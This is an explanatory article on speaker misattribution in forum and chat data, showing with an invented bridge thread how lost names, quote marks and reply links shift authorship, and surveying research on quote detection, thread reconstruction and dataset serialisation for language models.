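# Speaker misattribution in forum data and its effects on language models

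## Posts, quotes and replies, and how a language model reads them

Speaker misattribution means assigning text to someone other than the person who first wrote it, or to nobody when the writer's name was available. It happens easily in online forums because people often reply by copying part of an earlier post and writing underneath. Forum posts are also a common source of training text for language models, the programs behind chatbots. A forum's database records the author of each post and links it to the post it answers. But people who build training sets mostly want plain text, and converting a web page to plain text can remove names, quote marks and reply links, so that one person's claim appears under another person's name.

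Training on misattributed forum text might make a language model worse at persona consistency, which is keeping to one speaker's identity, facts and opinions through a conversation. It might also make the model worse at factual attribution, which is stating correctly who said or believes something. Both worries are reasonable, but nobody appears to have tested them directly by training a model on such text and measuring what changed. For now, any answer has to come from related evidence, which is hard to interpret without knowing what a forum stores and how much of it reaches the model.

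### A post is a record

A forum stores each post as a record, which is a set of named fields. Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, publishes its records, and their format is simple. A comment has an identifier, its author's username, a time, a text, and a "parent", which is the identifier of the comment or story it answers. Each record holds only one post, so a program rebuilds the discussion by following identifiers from post to post. The result is a reply tree, with the opening post at the root and every reply attached to the post it answers. All the posts under one opening post make up a thread.

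Researchers who study conversation use much the same design. *ConvoKit* (Chang, Chiam and colleagues, 2020), a toolkit that puts court transcripts, film dialogue and Reddit threads into one format, stores each utterance with exactly one speaker and the identifier of the utterance it replies to.

Recording one speaker per post is sensible for a database, but too coarse when posts quote other people. Hacker News has no field for quotations. Users mark a quoted line with a greater-than sign or italics, and the line is stored in the text field of the quoting user's post. A program can therefore misattribute a sentence even when the record is complete and accurate, because the record gives the post's author, who may not be the sentence's speaker (the person who first wrote it).

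### The bridge thread

Here is an invented thread with four posts.

| Post | Speaker | Parent | Time | New text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | none | 09:00 | The old bridge is safe. I drive a van over it every week. |
| 2 | Ben | 1 | 09:20 | It is not. The inspectors found rust in two cables. |
| 3 | Cy | 2 | 10:10 | The council has replaced both cables since then. |
| 4 | Dee | 1 | 09:45 | I think you are right. |

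Ben quotes Ana's first sentence before disagreeing with it. Cy quotes Ben's whole post, so Ana's sentence becomes a nested quote, a quotation inside another quotation. Dee replies directly to Ana without quoting anything.

A model cannot take in a tree, so someone has to write the tree out as one sequence, a step called serialisation. This version follows one branch to its end before starting the next:

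```
Ana, opening post
The old bridge is safe. I drive a van over it every week.

Ben, replying to Ana
Ana wrote:
> The old bridge is safe.
It is not. The inspectors found rust in two cables.

Cy, replying to Ben
Ben wrote:
> Ana wrote:
> > The old bridge is safe.
> It is not. The inspectors found rust in two cables.
The council has replaced both cables since then.

Dee, replying to Ana
I think you are right.
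```

"Ana wrote:" is an attribution line, and each greater-than sign adds one level of quotation, a habit that forums took over from email.

In *Can Unsupervised Knowledge Transfer from Social Discussions Help Argument Mining?*, Dutta, Das and colleagues (2022) used a different serialisation for threads from ChangeMyView, a debating forum on Reddit. They treated every path from an opening post down to a final reply as its own sequence, with a numbered user token before each post and special tokens around quoted passages. The bridge thread would become two sequences, one with Ana, Ben and Cy and one with Ana and Dee. The tokens show where a quotation starts and stops but not whose words it contains. That is enough when Ben quotes the post directly above his, but the speaker of Ana's sentence inside Cy's post still has to be worked out.

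### Predicting the next word means guessing who is writing

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given all the tokens before it. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, adjusts the model until it gives high probability to the tokens that came next in a huge amount of text. The model's only input is a string, so a name or a reply link must be written into the string for the model to receive it.

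Chatbots also receive a conversation as a single token sequence. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation for a widely used software library, explains that the stored list of roles and messages is converted into this form, with control tokens to mark whose turn it is. Without the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

Yet the identity of the writer matters a great deal to what comes next. Probability theory gives a way to write this down:

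p(next token | context) = Σ over speakers s of p(s | context) × p(next token | context, s)

The probability of a token can be found by multiplying, for each person who might be writing, the probability that they are the writer by the probability that they would use that token, then adding the results. A good predictor has to work out who is speaking, even though it is trained only to predict words.

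In a made-up example, Ana writes a post that begins "I still think the old bridge is". Ana would write "safe" next 80% of the time, and Ben would 10% of the time. If the post carries Ana's name and the model is 90% sure that she wrote it rather than Ben, it gives "safe" a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. Without a name, the model considers both equally likely to be the author, and the probability is 0.45, halfway between Ana's and Ben's. If the post carries Ben's name by mistake and the model is 90% sure that he wrote it, the probability is 0.17, close to Ben's. Training on this mislabelled post, with "safe" as the next word, would push the model towards expecting Ben to call the bridge safe.

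Wrong names were also worse than no names in a test of a real model. In *Voices as Handles*, Xu, Zheng and Harwath (2026) gave a text model meeting transcripts in which tags computed from each speaker's voice replaced written names. The model answered 83.69% of questions about the meetings correctly with the right tags, 81.76% with no tags, and 66.80% when the tags assigned the relevant turns to the wrong people. The model read these transcripts but wasn't trained on them, so the result applies to training only by analogy, if at all.

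The formula holds for any set of speakers, so it cannot show that a network keeps track of possible speakers. The idea that networks do something like this owes a lot to Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. Their hidden variable is a "concept", such as the usual order of facts in a short biography. They prove that the weight on every wrong concept approaches zero as the number of examples grows, provided the concepts are distinct enough. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, write the same sum and label its two factors "infer latent" and "condition on the latent". Replacing the concept with a speaker is a small step, and it suggests that attribution will be harder for a short reply such as "I think you are right", which gives almost no evidence about its author, than for a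 long post, which gives plenty.

The clearest demonstration that a language model can infer an author's type is a toy experiment in *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022). It imagines an encyclopedia written by three types of author: one believes a set of propositions A, another believes a different set B, and a third believes everything in both, including the contradictions. Andreas generated 10,000 short articles, each by a single unlabeled author, and trained a small network to predict them. Five tokens into an article, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When he set that state to the average for A-type articles, the network produced A-type propositions 89% of the time. So speaker inference can arise from next-token prediction alone, and it can steer what the model writes.

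But forums break one assumption behind this work, because a thread changes author every few lines. Andreas gives each article one author, Xie and colleagues draw one concept per document, and *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) ties one hidden context to each document. The formula still applies to a thread, but the guess about the speaker has to change at each post boundary and at the start and end of each quotation. Names, quote marks and layout are the main clues to where these changes happen.

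Models do seem to manage such jumps when the clues are there. In *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025), models took over one speaker's side of an existing dialogue, and on most measures their wording was closer to that speaker's earlier turns than to the other speaker's. The paper leaves open whether this holds in open-ended conversation, where the model has nobody to imitate. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) go further and argue that predicting how a forum discussion continues requires simulating its participants, including their goals and writing styles.

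### Four kinds of loss

Delete the quote marks from the bridge thread and keep everything else:

```
Ana, opening post
The old bridge is safe. I drive a van over it every week.

Ben, replying to Ana
Ana wrote:
The old bridge is safe.
It is not. The inspectors found rust in two cables.

Cy, replying to Ben
Ben wrote:
Ana wrote:
The old bridge is safe.
It is not. The inspectors found rust in two cables.
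The council has replaced both cables since then.

Dee, replying to Ana
I think you are right.
```

The attribution lines still show where a quotation begins, but nothing shows where it ends. In Ben's post, "It is not" and the sentence about rust now appear to be Ana's, so she seems to contradict herself. In Cy's post, those sentences and Cy's own sentence about the council all appear to be Ana's. Content helps a little, because people rarely call a bridge safe and immediately deny it, so a reader can infer a change of speaker there. No such contradiction marks the start of Cy's sentence. Repetition is a better guide. Any line in Cy's post that also appears in an earlier post is a quotation, and the rest is Cy's, so a reader can repair the damage as long as the earlier posts survive.

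Now keep the quote marks and delete the names:

```
Opening post
The old bridge is safe. I drive a van over it every week.

Reply to the opening post
> The old bridge is safe.
It is not. The inspectors found rust in two cables.

Reply to the post above
> > The old bridge is safe.
> It is not. The inspectors found rust in two cables.
The council has replaced both cables since then.

Reply to the opening post
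I think you are right.
```

The sentences are now unattributed, but none is attributed to the wrong person. It is still clear that the same person wrote the van sentence and the claim that opens the thread, but a reader cannot tell whether the last post comes from a newcomer or from someone who has already posted.

How well content can identify speakers without names depends on who is speaking. Xu and colleagues asked a strong 2026 model to count the participants in 120 unlabelled dialogues with the turn boundaries left in. Its count was exactly right for about 34% of the dialogues and within one for 72%. In *Speaker Fuzzy Fingerprints*, Ribeiro, Coheur and Carvalho (2025) used text alone to identify the speakers of lines from two television comedies, with 70.6% and 67.7% accuracy. Those characters are familiar and have catchphrases and a lot of dialogue to learn from. Strangers on a forum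 should be harder to identify, and Ribeiro and colleagues found that even in the comedies, any character could have said some of the lines.

The next loss looks harmless. Sort the posts by date and drop the reply links:

```
Ana
The old bridge is safe. I drive a van over it every week.

Ben
Ana wrote:
> The old bridge is safe.
It is not. The inspectors found rust in two cables.

Dee
I think you are right.

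Cy
Ben wrote:
> Ana wrote:
> > The old bridge is safe.
> It is not. The inspectors found rust in two cables.
The council has replaced both cables since then.
```

Every sentence is still attributed to the right speaker, but Dee, who agreed with Ana, now seems to agree with Ben that the bridge is dangerous. A reader can't correct this error from the content of her post. Ben's and Cy's replies avoid the same problem only because they quoted what they were answering.

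People also have more trouble with a flat list of messages than with a reply tree. In *LLMberjack* (Bottona, Penzo and colleagues, 2026), four annotators built group chats from artificial reply trees of 85 messages each, some with the tree on screen and some with a flat list. With the list, they switched between branches more often (a score of 0.37 against 0.22). Judges found the chats built with the tree more natural in about 66% of comparisons, and those built with the list more natural in 28%. The annotators also said the tree made them more certain who each message was addressed to. The study was tiny and did not count wrong addressees.

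Last, keep a single post, Cy's:

```
Cy
Ben wrote:
> Ana wrote:
> > The old bridge is safe.
> It is not. The inspectors found rust in two cables.
The council has replaced both cables since then.
```

Again no surviving sentence changes speaker. Ana's reason for her claim has gone, and so has Dee. (Had Dee's post been the survivor, there would be nothing left for anyone to be right about.) The real danger comes when losses combine. Take the names and quote marks out of this one post as well:

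```
The old bridge is safe. It is not. The inspectors found rust in two cables. The council has replaced both cables since then.
```

The words of three people now appear to come from one author. If a program still credits the post to Cy, it attributes the three sentences by Ana and Ben to him as well, and there is no earlier copy to show that they were quotations. The contradiction still suggests a change of speaker after the first sentence, but nothing shows that the remarks about the rust and the council came from different people. In Andreas's toy encyclopedia, this text would pass for the work of an author who believes both sides.

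### Where the mistake happens

Suppose a chatbot wrongly states that Ana thinks the cables are rusty. The mistake could be in the data, in what the model learned, or in how the model read the conversation in its prompt.

An error in the data means that the training text itself had Ben's words under Ana's name. Anyone with the forum's original records can check for this without running a model.

A learned error is a false association in the trained model, and it can arise even from accurate data. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining leads to errors even on error-free text. For arbitrary facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, they expect the error rate after pretraining to be at least the share of such facts that occur exactly once in the data. The authorship of forum remarks seems very similar, because most remarks appear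 once and their wording reveals little about who wrote them. A model trained on error-free threads should therefore still misname many posters if it answers from memory. It is also not yet easy to find the cause by looking inside the model. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) write in *Many Are My Names* that how a model internally represents who is speaking is underexplored, and their own study covers assistants, roleplay and story characters, not forum posters.

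A reading error happens when a model mixes people up even though the thread in its prompt is correctly labelled. Xu and colleagues built a test for something close to this. Several users talk to one shared assistant about the same topics but report different facts, and the model must then answer a question for one of them. With every written label correct, a nine-billion-parameter model got 71.88% right, so bad labels cannot explain any of its misses. Not all of the misses were confusions between people, however. The model scored lowest, at 56.90%, when it had to collect every item a user had mentioned, and overlooking one item may be enough to fail that task.

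There is a plausible mechanism for some of these errors. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, gave models lists such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and asked who loves pie. In short lists, models find the answer largely by its position. In a list of twenty items, they still rely on position near both ends, but in the middle it accounts for only about 20% of the behaviour of the small model the study examined most closely. Models compensate with other methods, including looking up the answer through the word in the question, so weak position information does not necessarily lead to a wrong answer. A long thread with many posters looks like a harder version of the same task, though the study did not test one.

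A reading error therefore does not prove that the training data was bad. Damaged threads in training may well be one reason a model confuses speakers, but showing this would require training two models, one on clean threads and one on damaged threads, and testing both on the same correctly labelled conversation.

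## Quoting in email and Usenet, and early work on recovering threads

The greater-than signs in the bridge thread come from email and Usenet, a network of public discussion groups older than the web. When a program copied an earlier message into a reply, it put a greater-than sign at the start of every copied line and an attribution line at the top, because messages were plain text and could not mark the quotation with a box or a colour.

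The number of signs before a line shows how deeply it is quoted, but not who wrote it. A line with n signs belongs to the person named in the nearest attribution line above it that has n − 1 signs. In Cy's post, the lines without a sign are Cy's. The sentence about rust has one sign, and the nearest attribution line with none is "Ben wrote:", so the sentence is Ben's. Ana's sentence has two signs, and it is attributed to her because the nearest attribution line with one sign is "> Ana wrote:".

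Quote signs show who wrote a line only if every level has its attribution line, and people delete those. Mailgun's *open sourcing our email signature parsing library*, a blog post from an email company, includes a reply from Jim to Danny in which "2.00pm: Present report" has two signs and the line after it has one. The only attribution line names Danny, who wrote the line with one sign. That line asks Jim to present "your report" an hour later, so the line with two signs is probably Jim's own, though only the content suggests this.

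Line wrapping does more damage, because it moves words from one person to another. Email programs used to break lines at a fixed width, usually between 70 and 80 characters. Take a limit of 24, which is absurdly narrow but suits the example. Ana's first sentence has 23 characters and fits on one line. When Ben quotes it, the sign and a space bring it to 25, and the last word drops down:

```
Ben, replying to Ana
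Ana wrote:
> The old bridge is
safe.
It is not. The
inspectors found rust in
two cables.
```

"Safe." has no sign, so the rule attributes it to Ben, and his post appears to begin by affirming what he then denies. If Cy quotes the post, "Safe." gains one sign and the rest of Ana's words gain a second, so "Safe." is still attributed to Ben. A later standard for plain-text email let programs distinguish these forced breaks from real ones if both the sender's and the recipient's programs supported it.

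Not everyone marked quoted text with the greater-than sign. Lampert, Dale and Paris (2009), in *Segmenting Email Message Text into Zones*, list the alternatives: some programs put a vertical bar before each line, some indented the old text, and some pasted it unchanged under a header with the sender's details. People also put their replies above the old text, below it or between its lines. Pasted text is easy to separate from a reply above the header, since everything under the header is old, but a reply written between the pasted lines looks the same as the old text.

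### Quote tags, Markdown and talk pages

Web forums could do better, and many did. A typical quote tag looks like this:

```
[quote=Ana]The old bridge is safe.[/quote]
It is not. The inspectors found rust in two cables.
```

The tag records the speaker and where the quotation starts and ends, and line wrapping cannot break it. But the tag and its contents are ordinary text in the reply box, so the person replying can edit them. They can delete the closing tag while trimming a long quotation, which makes it unclear where the quotation ends, or change the quoted words and leave Ana's name on them.

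*Internet Argument Corpus 2.0*, by Abbott, Ecker and colleagues, describes a database of posts from political debate sites. The paper reports that users often alter what they quote or take it from outside the thread, for example from Wikipedia. The database therefore stores each quotation separately from the post that contains it. Where the researchers could find the original, they recorded its position and any differences in wording.

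In *How can you say such things?!?*, Abbott, Walker and colleagues (2011) started with 10,003 quotations and the replies to them from 4forums.com, an American political forum. After they removed quotations they could not trace to an earlier post and any that failed their other checks, 8,242 were left, so up to 18% had no traceable source. This matters because more than half of the forum's posts (60,382 of 109,553) contained at least one quotation.

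People sometimes mix each other up even when names are on the screen. *Topic Independent Identification of Agreement and Disagreement in Social Media Dialogue* (Misra and Walker, 2017) reproduces a post from the same forum whose author complains to an opponent, "You may have mixed up who it is you're arguing against."

Reddit uses Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, in which a greater-than sign at the start of a paragraph turns it into a quotation. There is no attribution line unless the user types one. A reader assumes that the words come from the post directly above, which is wrong if the user is quoting an article or a post further up. Markdown also has a trap that works the opposite way to email wrapping:

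```
> The old bridge is safe.
It is not. The inspectors found rust in two cables.
```

No blank line separates the quoted text from Ben's denial, so Markdown treats them as a single quoted paragraph, and the web page shows the denial inside the quotation. A dataset built from the raw text will attribute the denial to Ben, but one built from the web page will attribute it to Ana.

Talk pages on Wikipedia, where editors discuss an article, have neither separate posts nor quote marks. The whole discussion is one document that anyone can edit. Editors indent a reply with colons, one more than the comment they are answering, and sign it by typing four tildes, which the software replaces with a name and a time. So the name comes after the words. That causes trouble when Ben puts his answer in the middle of Ana's comment:

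```
The old bridge is safe.
: It is not. The inspectors found rust in two cables. (Ben, 09:20)
I drive a van over it every week. (Ana, 09:00)
```

A program that assigns each stretch of text to the next signature below it will credit Ben with the claim that the bridge is safe. An unsigned comment causes the same error because its text runs into the next person's. Indentation is also unreliable. Editors often return to the left margin when a discussion is indented too far, and the number of colons then no longer shows which comment an editor is answering.

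### Finding the quoted lines

The obvious way to find quoted text in an email is to look for lines that start with a greater-than sign. Carvalho and Cohen (2004) tested this rule in *Learning to Extract Signature and Reply Lines from Email*. They gathered 617 messages from Usenet and their own inboxes and labelled all 33,013 lines by hand as quoted text, signature or something else. Of the lines the rule picked, 99.92% were quoted, but it found only 71.09% of the 5,587 quoted lines. Some of the lines it missed were attribution lines, which say who is being quoted. Carvalho and Cohen counted these as part of the quotation, but they have no greater-than sign when they introduce a first-level quotation.

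They then trained several models. Each line became a list of features, such as whether it started with the sign, whether it ended in "wrote:" or "writes:", and how much of it was punctuation. The list also included many of the same features for the lines before and after. This makes sense because an unmarked fragment between two marked lines is very likely the overflow from a wrapped quotation. The best model was a conditional random field, which chooses the labels for a whole message together instead of line by line. It found 96.15% of the quoted lines, and 98.17% of the lines it picked were right. The simple rule missed about 1,600 quoted lines, and the model missed about 215.

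Signatures matter because they can contain the words of someone other than the sender. In an example from Carvalho and Cohen, Cohen's signature includes a joke about a mime, credited to S. Wright. A program that attributed all unmarked text to the sender would attribute the joke to Cohen. Their best model labelled signature lines with 99.37% accuracy. In the separate task of deciding whether a message had a signature, the hard cases included signatures that were only a few quoted sentences.

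These scores did not carry over to office email. Lampert and colleagues tried the greater-than rule on messages from Enron, the collapsed energy company whose staff email became a public research collection, and it found under 10% of the quoted and forwarded lines. Microsoft Outlook was the most common program for writing these messages. They contrast this result with the rule's accuracy of more than 95% on Usenet, but that comparison exaggerates the drop. Only 17% of the lines in the Usenet collection were quoted, so a program that never detected a quotation would have been 83% accurate. It is fairer to compare the shares of quoted lines found, which were 71% on Usenet and under 10% on the Enron email. This is still a large drop, and it shows that a rule tested on one source may fail on a mixed collection.

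Their own system, Zebra, classified each piece of text by its length, position, punctuation and words. It separated what the sender wrote from everything else with 93.60% accuracy, and sorted text into nine types, including greetings and legal disclaimers, with 87.01% accuracy.

Neither system identifies the speaker of a quotation. Carvalho and Cohen use one label for quoted text at any depth, so Ana's and Ben's words in Cy's post would get the same label. Zebra's category for quoted replies can include the sender's own earlier words, as in Jim's message to Danny. The labels are enough to stop a program from crediting Cy with other people's sentences, but attributing those sentences to Ana and Ben requires the attribution lines or the earlier messages.

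### Rebuilding the reply tree

When reply links are lost, a program has to infer which earlier message each reply answers. Most early methods took two posts at a time and decided whether the later one answered the earlier one, using the time between them, the number of posts in between and the words they shared. Abbott, Walker and colleagues describe work on Usenet in which Wang and Rosé were 70% accurate at identifying the post that a given reply answered.

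Judging each link separately ignores how the links fit together. *Thread Reconstruction in Conversational Data using Neural Coherence Models* (Nguyen, Boussaha and colleagues, 2017) instead scored whole reply trees, using threads from the technology site CNET. *Coherence Modeling of Asynchronous Conversations* (Mohiuddin, Joty and Nguyen, 2018) developed the method further.

The score measures coherence only by how nouns recur from sentence to sentence. For each sentence, the program records whether a given noun is the subject, the object, in some other role, or absent. In the bridge thread, "cables" has some other role in Ben's post ("rust in two cables") and is the object in Cy's ("replaced both cables"). The program arranges these roles in a grid, with one column for each path from the opening post to a final reply. The two mentions of the cables fall in the same column if Cy is answering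 Ben, and in different columns if Cy is answering Ana. A neural network computes a single score for the whole tree from small patches of the grid.

To train it, the researchers paired each real tree with false trees made from the same posts and penalised the network by this amount:

max(0, 1 − score of the real tree + score of the false tree)

If the real tree scores 0.7 and the false one 0.5, the penalty is 0.8. The penalty is zero once the real tree scores at least one point higher than the false one. To rebuild an unknown thread, the program scores every possible tree and keeps the one with the highest score.

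The number of possible trees grows quickly with the length of a thread, because the only restriction is that each post after the first must answer an earlier one. In the bridge thread, Ben can only be answering Ana, Dee could be answering Ana or Ben, and Cy could be answering any of the three, which gives 1 × 2 × 3 = 6 trees. In general, n posts allow (n − 1)! trees. Five posts allow 24, ten allow 362,880 and fifteen allow about 87 billion. Mohiuddin and colleagues therefore limited this test to threads of at most five posts. They used 1,200 threads, with an average of 3.8 posts each.

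| Method | Whole thread correct | Accuracy on single links | F1 on single links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every post answers the one before it | 27.00% | 61.83% | 52.00 |
| Every post answers the opening post | 25.67% | 58.19% | 48.23 |
| Every post answers the earlier post with the most similar wording | 27.66% | 60.30% | 50.56 |
| Coherence score | 30.33% | 62.81% | 53.59 |

F1 combines the share of predicted links that are real with the share of real links found. The coherence score did best on every measure, but on single links it was only one percentage point more accurate than assuming that everyone answers the previous post. It got fewer than a third of threads entirely right, even though a thread of three posts has only two possible trees. The 2017 version similarly got 26.40% of whole threads right, against 20.00% for the best simple method, and had almost no advantage on single links.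 Nguyen and colleagues found that most of its incorrect trees had one of two trivial shapes, with every post answering the previous one or every post answering the first.

Dee's post shows one limit of the approach. "I think you are right" contains no noun to trace through the thread, so a score based on nouns is almost no help in telling whether she agrees with Ana or Ben.

Real threads are also much longer. In *The Branch Not Taken*, Meital, Rokach and colleagues (2024) collected conversations of at least ten comments from three Reddit forums and found averages of 55 to 76 comments. A few enormous threads raise these averages, but a thread of 18 comments was typical in one of the forums, and even that allows about 356 trillion trees. Meital and colleagues studied an easier question, whether a new comment would answer the latest comment on some branch or start a new branch higher up. In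 all three forums, a model that used only timing and the shape of the tree had a better F1 than one that used only the text (0.62 against 0.50 on ChangeMyView), so a person who has only the text of a thread lacks the more useful evidence.

### Separating interleaved chats

Live chat has a different problem because several conversations run at once in a single stream, without reply links. Each line is labeled with its speaker's name, but nothing in the log marks which lines belong together. Researchers call the task of grouping them conversation disentanglement.

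The standard data for disentangling conversations comes from Kummerfeld, Athreya and colleagues (2018), in *A Large-Scale Corpus for Conversation Disentanglement*. Five annotators with computing backgrounds spent about 240 hours reading 77,563 chat messages, nearly all from a help channel for the Ubuntu operating system, and linking each one to the message or messages it answered. *Structural Characterization for Dialogue Disentanglement* (2021) calls the result the largest and most influential benchmark for the task.

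People also find it hard to separate conversations. On the test messages, the annotators' agreement about individual links was good (0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). But a disagreement about one link can merge two conversations or split one, and when Kummerfeld and colleagues counted only conversations that matched exactly, the annotators' F1 was 49.5. Their best single model, a small neural network that used time, shared words and mentions of names, scored 36.2 on the same measure. The names help a lot because about 48% of messages in the channel include the name of the person they are addressed to. Film and television scripts don't follow this convention, and Chang, Chen and Bamman (2023) had to annotate a separate collection of scripts for *Dramatic Conversation Disentanglement*.

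The more important finding concerns data that researchers were already using. In 2015, Lowe and colleagues had released the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, 930,000 conversations that a set of simple rules had extracted from the same channel. Hundreds of papers cited it, and many used it to train dialogue systems. Nobody had been able to check the rules against human judgement, because there was no suitable annotated data. Kummerfeld and colleagues now had some:

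| Condition of the extracted conversation | Share |
|---|---|
| Correct, or correct up to the point where it stops | 20% |
| Messages missing | 58% |
| Messages from another conversation added | 3% |
| Both faults | 19% |

Where the only error was missing messages, an average of 56% of the conversation was lost. In 47% of all cases, the first message was not the real start, so the question people were answering was often missing. In one example, applying the rules left out both the question and the final solution and inserted a remark from a different discussion. A reader would take that remark as an answer to the person asking for help. Its author is named correctly, but it seems to address the wrong person, like Dee's agreement in the flat version of the bridge thread.

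The rules failed because they relied on poor assumptions about chat. One was that if all the messages in which a user names someone belong to one conversation, the user's other messages do too, which was true 52.2% of the time. Another was that two people rarely answer the same opening question, but 37.7% of the openings that got any answer got several. The rules also joined messages that were days apart, and every one of 20 extracted conversations that ran for more than 24 hours was wrong.

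Kummerfeld and colleagues came closest in this early work to testing whether damaged threads harm the systems trained on them. They extracted a new set of conversations with their own model, then trained dialogue systems on either the old set or the new one to pick the next message. On new conversations, the stronger system ranked the correct message first 67% of the time after training on the old set and 74% after training on the new one, even though the old set had nine times as many conversations. On old conversations, it did so 72% of the time after training on the old set and 53% after training on the new one.

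So the faults in the data changed what the systems learned. But each system did best on conversations like the ones it had trained on, and a program also produced the new set, so the test does not show that cleaner data makes a better system overall. The test is also evidence about misattribution only by analogy, because the names in the chat log were correct throughout and the faults were in which messages were selected.

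### How often people quote in order to disagree

When a quote mark disappears, the quoted sentence seems to belong to the person who quoted it. This would be a fairly mild error if people mostly quoted what they agreed with. The original writer would lose credit, but the person quoting would be credited with a view they shared. Ben's case is worse because he quoted Ana to contradict her, so he appears to hold the view he was disputing.

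The best early evidence comes from the Internet Argument Corpus, a collection of 4forums posts that Walker, Fox Tree and colleagues introduced in *A Corpus for Research on Deliberation and Debate* (2012). Abbott, Walker and colleagues had five to seven people read each quotation with its reply and rate the reply from −5 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). They counted a reply as agreeing if its average rating was above 1. The share of replies that agreed ranged from 5% on legalising marijuana to 25% on the death penalty, and was 9% to 11% on the three busiest topics (evolution, gun control and abortion).

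The sample over-represented replies that opened with certain words, such as "no", "but" and "yes". The researchers later corrected for this by drawing 2,847 pairs in natural proportions. From these they took a test set of 682, half agreeing and half disagreeing. Agreement was scarce, so they probably used every agreeing pair, which would mean that about 12% of the natural sample agreed.

The other 88% did not necessarily disagree, since many replies neither agree nor disagree. Rosenthal and McKeown (2015), in *I Couldn't Agree More*, applied a stricter standard to the same corpus, with cut-offs of −2 for disagreement and 2 for agreement. They also covered two other sites. On Create Debate, users choose a side when they post, so the labels come from the users.

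| Site | Agree | Disagree | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4forums | 428 | 1,236 | 4,276 |
| Wikipedia talk pages | 38 | 148 | 636 |
| Create Debate | 38,195 | 60,991 | 86,293 |

In Rosenthal and McKeown's count, 21% of replies on 4forums clearly disagreed and 7% clearly agreed. Misra and Walker give a much higher figure for disagreement in online ideological debates, 80% to 90% depending on the topic. The two are hard to reconcile, since disagreement on 4forums comes to only 74% even when neutral replies are excluded. It is safer to compare clear disagreement with clear agreement. Disagreement was nearly three times as common on 4forums, nearly four times on the talk pages and 1.6 times on Create Debate. When a quote mark is lost on sites like these, the person replying is therefore more likely to be credited with a view they reject than one they share, though most often their reply takes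 no clear position on that view.

People go to all three to argue, or at least to settle what an article should contain. None of these counts covers a help forum such as CNET, which could easily be different. Disagreement also comes in degrees. Misra and Walker count replies such as "I'm not so sure of that" as a form of rejection, but a person who says this doubts a claim without believing the opposite.

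Disagreement is at best a weak clue, for a reader or a program, to where one speaker stops and the next begins. Abbott, Walker and colleagues found that 66% of their annotators took a reply beginning with "no" as disagreement, compared with about 50% for replies with no such opening word. Their best program told agreement from disagreement with 68% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, even though it was given the exact end of the quotation. Researchers have since used language models to repair text where these boundaries are lost.

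## How training datasets turn a thread into one text, 2015 to now

The rules used in 2015 to extract conversations from the Ubuntu chat channel damaged most of them. Anyone who builds a training set from a forum must similarly choose which posts to combine into one text, how to order them and how to label them. A bad choice can separate a reply from the post it answers or hide who wrote a post, even when the forum's records are perfect.

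### Five ways to write out the bridge thread

Dataset builders can make each post a separate text, pair each reply with the post it answers, or follow each path from the opening post to a final reply, as Dutta and colleagues did. They can also keep the whole thread together, with posts ordered by date or branch by branch (depth-first order). The table below shows what each method does to the bridge thread. Its fourth column includes quotations.

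| Method | Number of texts | Copies of Ana's post | Copies of "The old bridge is safe" | Post just before Dee's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single posts | 4 | 1 | 3 | none |
| Post and reply pairs | 3 | 2 | 5 | Ana's |
| Paths to each final reply | 2 | 2 | 4 | Ana's |
| Whole tree, branch by branch | 1 | 1 | 3 | Cy's |
| Whole thread, by date | 1 | 1 | 3 | Ben's |

The choice of arrangement affects Dee's post most, because she quotes nothing. Pairs and paths put it directly after Ana's post, which it answers. Branch-by-branch order puts it after Cy's post, so it needs a label or an indent to show that Dee is answering Ana. Without one, she seems to agree with Cy, which does little harm here because Cy is also defending the bridge. Date order, as before, makes her seem to agree with Ben.

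The methods also differ in whether they keep the source of a quotation. A path keeps Ana's original alongside Cy's post, a pair keeps only Ben's copy of it, and a single post keeps neither. Single posts are therefore the worst option once the quote marks are gone, although they look the safest because they never put two posts in the wrong order.

Paths have a different fault because they repeat earlier posts. If every post above the last level gets three replies and the thread goes four levels below the opening post, there are 3^4 = 81 final replies, each ending its own path. The opening post is in all 81 paths, each direct reply to it is in 27, and each final reply is in one, so a wrong name on the opening post would appear 81 times. In general, with b replies per post and d levels below the opening post, a post at level k appears b^(d−k) times.

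*MultiTalk* (2021), which introduces a collection of branching dialogues, deals with this by changing what the model trains on. It makes one text for every utterance, containing that utterance and everything that led up to it, and then applies this penalty to each token:

loss = −log p(token | all earlier tokens) if the token is in the final utterance, and 0 otherwise

The bridge thread would give four texts: Ana alone, Ana and Ben, Ana and Ben and Cy, and Ana and Dee. Ana's post is in all four, but the model trains to predict it only once and otherwise uses it as context. This works for dialogues without quotations. In a forum thread, a quotation inside the final post counts as part of that post, so the model would still train to predict Ana's sentence three times, in her own post, in Ben's and in Cy's.

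### When three people look like two

*DialoGPT* (Zhang, Sun et al., 2019) trained a conversational model on Reddit comments from 2005 to 2017. Each path from the root of a discussion to a final reply became one dialogue, unless it contained web links, offensive language, very bland replies or more than 200 words. That left 147,116,725 dialogues with 1.8 billion words, or about 12 words per dialogue, so the model had few clues in the wording to who was speaking.

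They joined the turns of each dialogue into one long text. If the turns are T₁ to T_K, training raises this probability:

p(T₂, …, T_K | T₁) = p(T₂ | T₁) × p(T₃ | T₁, T₂) × … × p(T_K | T₁, …, T_{K−1})

The model learns to predict each turn after the first from everything before it. The formula has no term for who wrote a turn, and no speaker labels appear in the description of the format.

This matters because a path on Reddit can contain any number of people. Ana might write a post and Ben might answer, and the third turn might come from Ana or from Cy. Without labels, the two cases look the same. A chatbot treats the exchange as two parties taking turns, so Cy's words end up in Ana's position. In the bridge thread nobody would notice, because Ana could well have said "The council has replaced both cables since then." But if Cy had written "They should close it tomorrow," the first party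 would seem to call the bridge safe and, one turn later, want it closed.

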